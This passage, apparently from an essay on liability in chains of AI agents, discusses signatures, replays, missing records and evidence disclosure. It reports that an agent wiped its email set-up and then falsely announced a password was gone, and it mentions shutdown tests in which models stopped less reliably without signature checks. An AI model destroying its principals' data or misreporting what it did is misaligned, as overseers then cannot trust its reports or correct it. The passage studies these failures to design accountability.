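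Some experiments that were not about liability suggest how such tools would perform. In shutdown tests by Biyani and colleagues, six of the seven models stopped more reliably when they could check a signature, so proof of identity can make agents easier to control as well as to trace. Replays are less dependable. Luan and colleagues found that a failed run replayed unchanged does not always fail in the same way, so a firm whose component appeared to be at fault after a single replay could fairly ask for more.

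False records are a harder problem than altered ones. A signature shows that nobody has changed a message since the sender signed it, but an agent can also sign a false report. The agent that wiped its email set-up and announced that a password was gone could have signed that false announcement. The best protection is a second record, such as the supplier's own books, kept by somebody with different interests.

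Missing records become more likely as a composite grows. Suppose a task passes from agent to agent, and each has a 95% chance of properly recording who instructed it. With five agents, the full record is complete 77% of the time, and with twenty, only 36%. One missing record can prevent anyone from tracing a harm back to the person who ordered the work.

The law can give firms a reason to keep records of their part of the chain. Under the product directive, a court presumes a defect when a firm fails to disclose relevant evidence. But the duty to disclose covers only evidence that is "at the defendant's disposal", so a firm that never kept a log has nothing to hand over. The patient would then have to rely on the presumption for excessively difficult cases, and show that a defect was likely without the record that might have proved it. To avoid this, the hospital could specify in all four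 contracts what each component must log, how long the log must be kept, and who else must hold a copy.
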